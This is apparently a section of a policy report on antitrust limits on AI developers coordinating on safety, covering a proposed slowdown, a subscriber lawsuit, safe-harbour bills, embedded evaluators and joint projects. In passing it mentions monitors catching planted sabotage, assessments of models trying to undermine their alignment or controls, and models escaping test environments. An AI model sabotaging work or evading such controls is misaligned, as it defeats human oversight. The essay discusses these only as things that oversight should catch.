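In June 2026 Felstead warned that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause. Anthropic had recently written that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

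On 12 September, Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress and acknowledged that some coordination on pace would be legally difficult and need government support. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to join them. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a day later Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, said that work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun several weeks earlier. Amodei and Altman may have had different kinds of agreement in mind. Companies can start on common safety requirements without an exemption, but they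 would be unwise to agree on limits to the pace of development without one.

Also on 15 September, Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Since Ferguson had wanted to keep the old guidelines, he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

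Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and are asking for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

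The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies only on public statements and press reports. The subscribers who sued treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the waiver request shows the companies knew the legal risk. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason to keep quiet about legal doubts they should raise with the government.

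The subscribers must first show that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must describe facts that suggest rivals agreed to act alike; parallel behavior alone isn't enough. Public support for a general idea is weak evidence, especially when nobody had said how much development should slow. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers, but working together on safety for several weeks is different from agreeing to delay products. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so they would have to argue that models would have improved even faster without the alleged agreement.

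The complaint doesn't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers object to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements", as their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, put it, but not to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Antitrust law makes a similar distinction, since it generally lets rivals lobby together for a rule that they couldn't lawfully impose themselves.

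The administration's position seemed to harden in October. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei described in September.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and listed steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Both approaches avoid the problem with Section 1, because neither obeying a law nor acting alone is a conspiracy.

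### Change the law, clarify it or regulate?

The most detailed proposal for an exemption is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create a safe harbour for companies that share information or help each other deal with six kinds of serious AI risk. These risks include AI helping to make biological weapons and people losing a substantial part of their ability to oversee AI or switch it off. The Act would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing a model.

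To use the protection, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. They would also have to limit other uses of what they learned from each other and notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to make the risks worse, even if the companies meant well.

An article in Just Security argues that guidance from the agencies would not be enough, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The *Buist* suit supports this, since four subscribers brought it without help from the federal government. In an earlier case, companies remained uncertain even after the agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent them from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015. The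 article's writers have an interest in the bill, because their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised its sponsors.

In a March article, Felstead suggests two similar changes. Congress could write an AI exemption modelled on the one for cybersecurity, or amend the NCRPA to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a specific risk. These limits would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review. He also suggests new guidance as a faster step and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

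Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name them or say how many answered, so the report is better evidence of their reasons than of what antitrust lawyers in general think. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily.

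They disagreed about how much guidance could achieve. Some thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because the engineers decision arguably forbids it and officials would then face pressure to consider other social goals. If that is right, agencies can use guidance to explain that sharing and testing are usually legal, but not to make a slowdown legal.

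Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks existing law gives developers more room than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

The third position is that governments should make the rules. One expert on the Chamber's panel preferred regulation in advance because the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. Karpf likewise questions whether the industry should police itself. Felstead calls a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. A law would also bind companies that refused to join a private agreement. But lawmakers would still have to set the thresholds, and the companies they regulated would have most of the relevant information.

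### Does legal fear prevent cooperation?

Fear of antitrust law has probably prevented some useful cooperation, but less than developers often suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement to share information three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a few months later. If legal uncertainty were the main obstacle, cooperation should have fallen after the withdrawal. Cooperation might still have grown faster if the guidelines had stayed in place.

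The best evidence that developers fear antitrust law is their response to distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. American developers say that Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12 to 18 months down to 4 to 6 months. He said that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

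This evidence is persuasive because the members would profit from stopping distillation, so the law is a better explanation for their restraint. When developers fail to agree on a slower pace, the reason may also be that each wants to win. But Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption. Countering distillation could also mean jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which carries more legal risk than sharing most safety results.

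Other gaps in cooperation are harder to blame on the law. Developers don't need an agreement to publish failed safety experiments, yet many of those results probably stay private. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that doesn't want to share can say its lawyers advised against it, and outsiders can't check whether that's true.

Competition law may matter most for modest coordination on timing. A recent executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. If several companies would prefer to allow 90 days, but none wants to wait longer than its rivals, they would need an agreement that delays their products. A safe harbour could help, although the government could also simply ask for 90 days.

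### Which proposals would protect diversity of approaches?

None of the main proposals requires developers to keep pursuing different safety methods. As Just Security describes it, the bill in Congress would protect warnings, assistance and delays. Most warnings leave companies free to choose their own remedies, and a delay would give them time to test more. But the bill would also protect a group of companies that spent the whole delay on the same method.

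New guidelines could do more if the agencies brought back the old safety zone for joint research. Suppose only the five best-known frontier developers could do a certain kind of research. Two of them could work together and leave three independent efforts, the minimum the safety zone requires. A project among three would leave only two and fall outside the zone. It might still be legal, but the companies would have to justify it.

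That test counts separate research efforts, whether or not their methods differ. Three companies that all train their models on feedback from people would pass, even though the same flaw could cause all three efforts to fail. The agencies could also ask whether an agreement would end work on a method that nobody else is pursuing. They already ask a similar question about mergers between drug companies, where the projects are easier to compare. For AI safety, they would probably need technical advisers from outside the companies.

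Regulation, like a standard, would leave developers free to try different safety methods only if it required a result instead of a technique. For example, a law that required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning would have looked sensible in 2025 but would already be losing its value. A private standard that made the same mistake would be easier to abandon, and a competitor it harmed could sue.

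The 1978 engineers decision may be a poor rule for deciding how fast to build a dangerous technology, because it keeps judges from considering the danger. It is more useful for preventing early convergence on one method, because companies can't defend a ban on rival methods simply by saying that their own is safer. But antitrust law applies only to agreements, so it doesn't stop five developers from separately copying the same method.

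## Which arrangements could share results and keep approaches varied?

Developers can share results and still try different safety methods if they exchange evidence but let separate teams choose what to work on. They could exchange evidence by publishing failures, sharing results at intervals, setting standards for results, or admitting outside assessors. A single joint project would make sharing easiest, but unusual methods would survive only if its managers protected them.

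### Policies that preserve variety

In 2023, philosophers of science reviewed the mechanisms that keep approaches varied in simulations and concluded that most would not make good policy.

Limiting communication is impractical, because scientists want to share their work. A government would have to take a step like cutting funding for conferences or slowing journals. That would delay research on easy problems as well as hard ones, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart in advance. Encouraging stubbornness is also impractical, because policy can't easily change people's personalities.

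Other mechanisms are unfair. In one simulation, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, which still learns from everyone. The marginalised group then reaches accurate beliefs more often, for the same reason that companies can gain by withholding results. The reviewers don't want to preserve this injustice, and conclude that science should support marginalised researchers and promote their work, because these researchers may know something the others have missed.

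They also want governments to require companies to share research, and funders to spread money across topics. A funder could give most of its money to the leading approaches and reserve some for unpopular ones. When experts disagree about which proposals are promising, it could reject the clearly bad ones and choose among the rest by lottery, with better odds for proposals reviewers prefer. Laboratories with specialised equipment can't switch topics quickly, so those working on unpopular approaches would need long grants.

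Funders have little influence over frontier developers, but they can buy computing time for outsiders to test methods the companies neglect. Funders should sometimes keep supporting a method that clearly performs worse than the alternatives, because in a problem with many local optima, a poor method can lead to a better one.

### Sharing at intervals

Researchers can get some of the benefits of isolation without keeping secrets for long. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which published the first image of a black hole in 2019, had four teams separately turn its data into images using different methods. The teams compared their images only afterwards, so none could have copied another's mistake, and the similarity of the results was good evidence that the images were accurate.

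AI developers could exchange safety results every three months and work independently in between, like the groups that did well with intermittent contact in the route-finding experiment. A result would wait about six and a half weeks on average before being shared. That delay matters little for a training method that takes months to test, but it is dangerous for a new jailbreak or a model that has broken out of its test environment, so developers should report those immediately. Delays are also riskier for capability research, because in Gan's model the head start they create gives developers a reason to race.

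The schedule would fail if developers learned each other's results early from new recruits or product launches. It also only postpones copying, because after each exchange every developer could switch to the method with the best scores. Managers would still have to keep some teams on the alternatives.

### Publishing data and failures

Developers could also publish all their safety results, including failures, and decide separately what to try next. The philosophers argue for requiring publication because secretive companies benefit from public research without adding to it. But a company that must publish everything may do less research, so they suggest letting it keep results private for a set period before publishing.

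That period could be short for safety methods, because developers rarely profit much from keeping them secret and a result about one model may be out of date when the next appears. Detailed tests of safeguards are an exception because attackers could use them, so developers might share those only with each other.

A company could publish its successes and never write up its failures. American law addresses this problem in drug research by requiring companies to register many clinical trials and report the results, so people can see when results are missing. If AI developers registered each large safety experiment before it began, an outside assessor could check that every entry eventually had a result. Entries could stay confidential until then to keep rivals from seeing a developer's plans.

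### Standards that name a result

A standard that specifies a result could, for example, require a monitor to catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts while raising false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks. One developer could meet it by reading the model's written reasoning, and another by reading its internal activity.

Measurement is the hard part because developers may tune their methods to a published test. Repeated attempts also make results less reliable. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries 20 such methods, with independent results, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Evaluators could prevent much of this by keeping their tests secret, changing them often and limiting the number of attempts.

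Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or disprove each developer's own safety claims. Developers would have to defend whichever method they rely on, such as monitoring or training. This accommodates different methods better than a common test does, but it makes companies harder to compare. It also gives developers a reason to make modest claims that are easy to defend.

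### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can learn about problems that a company won't describe in public. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR can examine material the company keeps private, and it will publish its conclusions.

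Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under the reported terms, Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

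OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's, using the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

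| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models, selected tests and related records |
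| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Public reports; may explain the limits on its work | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms give assessors less than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise.

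Even deep access may produce little public evidence. In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and say how the redactions affected its evidence. But other developers who rely on those conclusions can't check them properly, so mistakes can spread.

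The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models has a similar drawback. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals won't see them, even though new dangers may appear first in the strongest models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes the problems harder for attackers to exploit, but another developer's model may have the same fault. Assessors could warn that developer in confidence if their contracts allowed it.

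Independence is another concern. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Quarterly reports would also suit sharing results at intervals.

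METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its agreements allowed, it could publish a warning, without naming either company, when both had tried the same idea without success. But if an assessor in this position always ran the same tests or openly preferred one safety method, both companies would have a reason to conform. Using several assessors with different specialities reduces that risk.

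An assessor that knows several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies can limit the danger by keeping assessors' work on company premises and devices, as Transluce's agreement provides.

### The case for a single joint project

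Members of a single project would have no reason to race each other, and all their safety teams could see the same results. The members could also pool scarce researchers and run experiments that none of them could afford alone.

Another argument for a joint project is that separate AI systems might conflict even if each does what its developer wants. Suppose one system offers another 40% of a disputed resource, but the second has a rule of rejecting anything below half. They could end up in a fight that leaves both worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that systems developed separately are more likely to have incompatible rules, because they learned to bargain in different settings.

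Developers could avoid this by building one system, or by training separate systems to bargain in compatible ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks one system would be better for society, but sees some reasons for developers to prefer separate ones. An agreement on compatibility should be easier to keep than an agreement on pace, since a developer that broke the compatibility agreement would hurt itself as well as its rival. Agreeing on compatibility would also let developers keep using different safety methods.

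### How layers of approval affect variety

One organisation could in principle try everything that several could, but its employees have to persuade managers, who may turn down a good idea. Farrell and colleagues model this as a chain of reviewers, any of whom can reject a proposed project. In their example, a fifth of proposals are good. A good proposal has a 10% chance of success if someone funds it, and a bad one never succeeds. Each reviewer approves 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones. Running a project costs 5, and a firm earns 300 if it is the only one to succeed.

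The table gives the number of projects the whole industry would run, calculated from their formulas.

| Levels of approval | Reviews cost nothing | Each review costs 0.2 | Each review costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 22 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 23 | 11 | 0 |

A few levels of approval increase the number of projects if reviews cost nothing, because firms fund more projects when a larger share of them are good, but extra levels reduce the number if reviews are expensive. With three levels, a firm needs about 17 reviews for every project it approves. A joint project may have more levels than its members had separately. In one version of the model, firms add levels when they have fewer rivals, because each firm does more research and can spread the cost of management across more projects.

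These figures assume an endless supply of good proposals, so a firm that rejects one can find another. With three levels, a good proposal has only a 22% chance of approval, which is a serious loss if only a few safety methods could work. If the proposal goes instead to three separate organisations with one reviewer each, the chance that at least one approves it rises to 94%, but the chance that at least one approves a bad proposal also rises, from 6% to 78%. Separate organisations are therefore better when trials are inexpensive and good ideas are rare. A long chain of approval makes more sense for experiments that use a large part of the budget.

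### Parallel routes in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of a single hierarchy that funded several paths. A bomb needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody knew which production method would work. The project's leaders built full-scale plants to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion and by electromagnetic separation, as well as reactors to make plutonium. They dropped another enrichment method, the centrifuge, before building a full-scale plant for it. The United States used a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

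Another useful method came from outside the project. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed liquid thermal diffusion for the US Navy, and the project's leaders made little use of his work until 1944, when their own uranium plants were having problems. They built a thermal diffusion plant within months, and it supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. If the project had controlled all the research, the method might not have been ready.

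The leaders could also see how much material each plant produced, whereas managers of an AI safety project couldn't directly measure how well a method would work on future models. The wartime project also had a budget of about $2 billion. A joint AI project with less money, or under pressure to show quick results, might close the teams that looked weaker.

### Proposals for a joint AI project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a programme could end the race among American companies, but its goal would be to win the race with China. Its managers would have good reason to favour whichever safety method delayed them least, and secrecy could keep academics from testing the alternatives.

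Forethought's research note on a single Western project tentatively opposes it, arguing that centralising development would concentrate a great deal of power and might intensify competition with China even as it reduced competition within the West.

Some researchers prefer a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Physicists from many countries share CERN's largest accelerator, but two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, built detectors with different designs. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012, so each result was a check on the other. An AI laboratory could share computing power and test models among teams that chose their own safety methods. The laboratory wouldn't end the race unless companies also stopped training their own frontier models, and an agreement to stop would raise the same legal problems as any other agreement on pace.

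Whoever allocated the computing power could still narrow the search. Similarly, some physicists opposed the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, because they feared it would take money from other branches of physics. A joint AI laboratory could reserve part of its computing power for unpopular methods and let several independent panels award it, with each proposal needing only one panel's approval.
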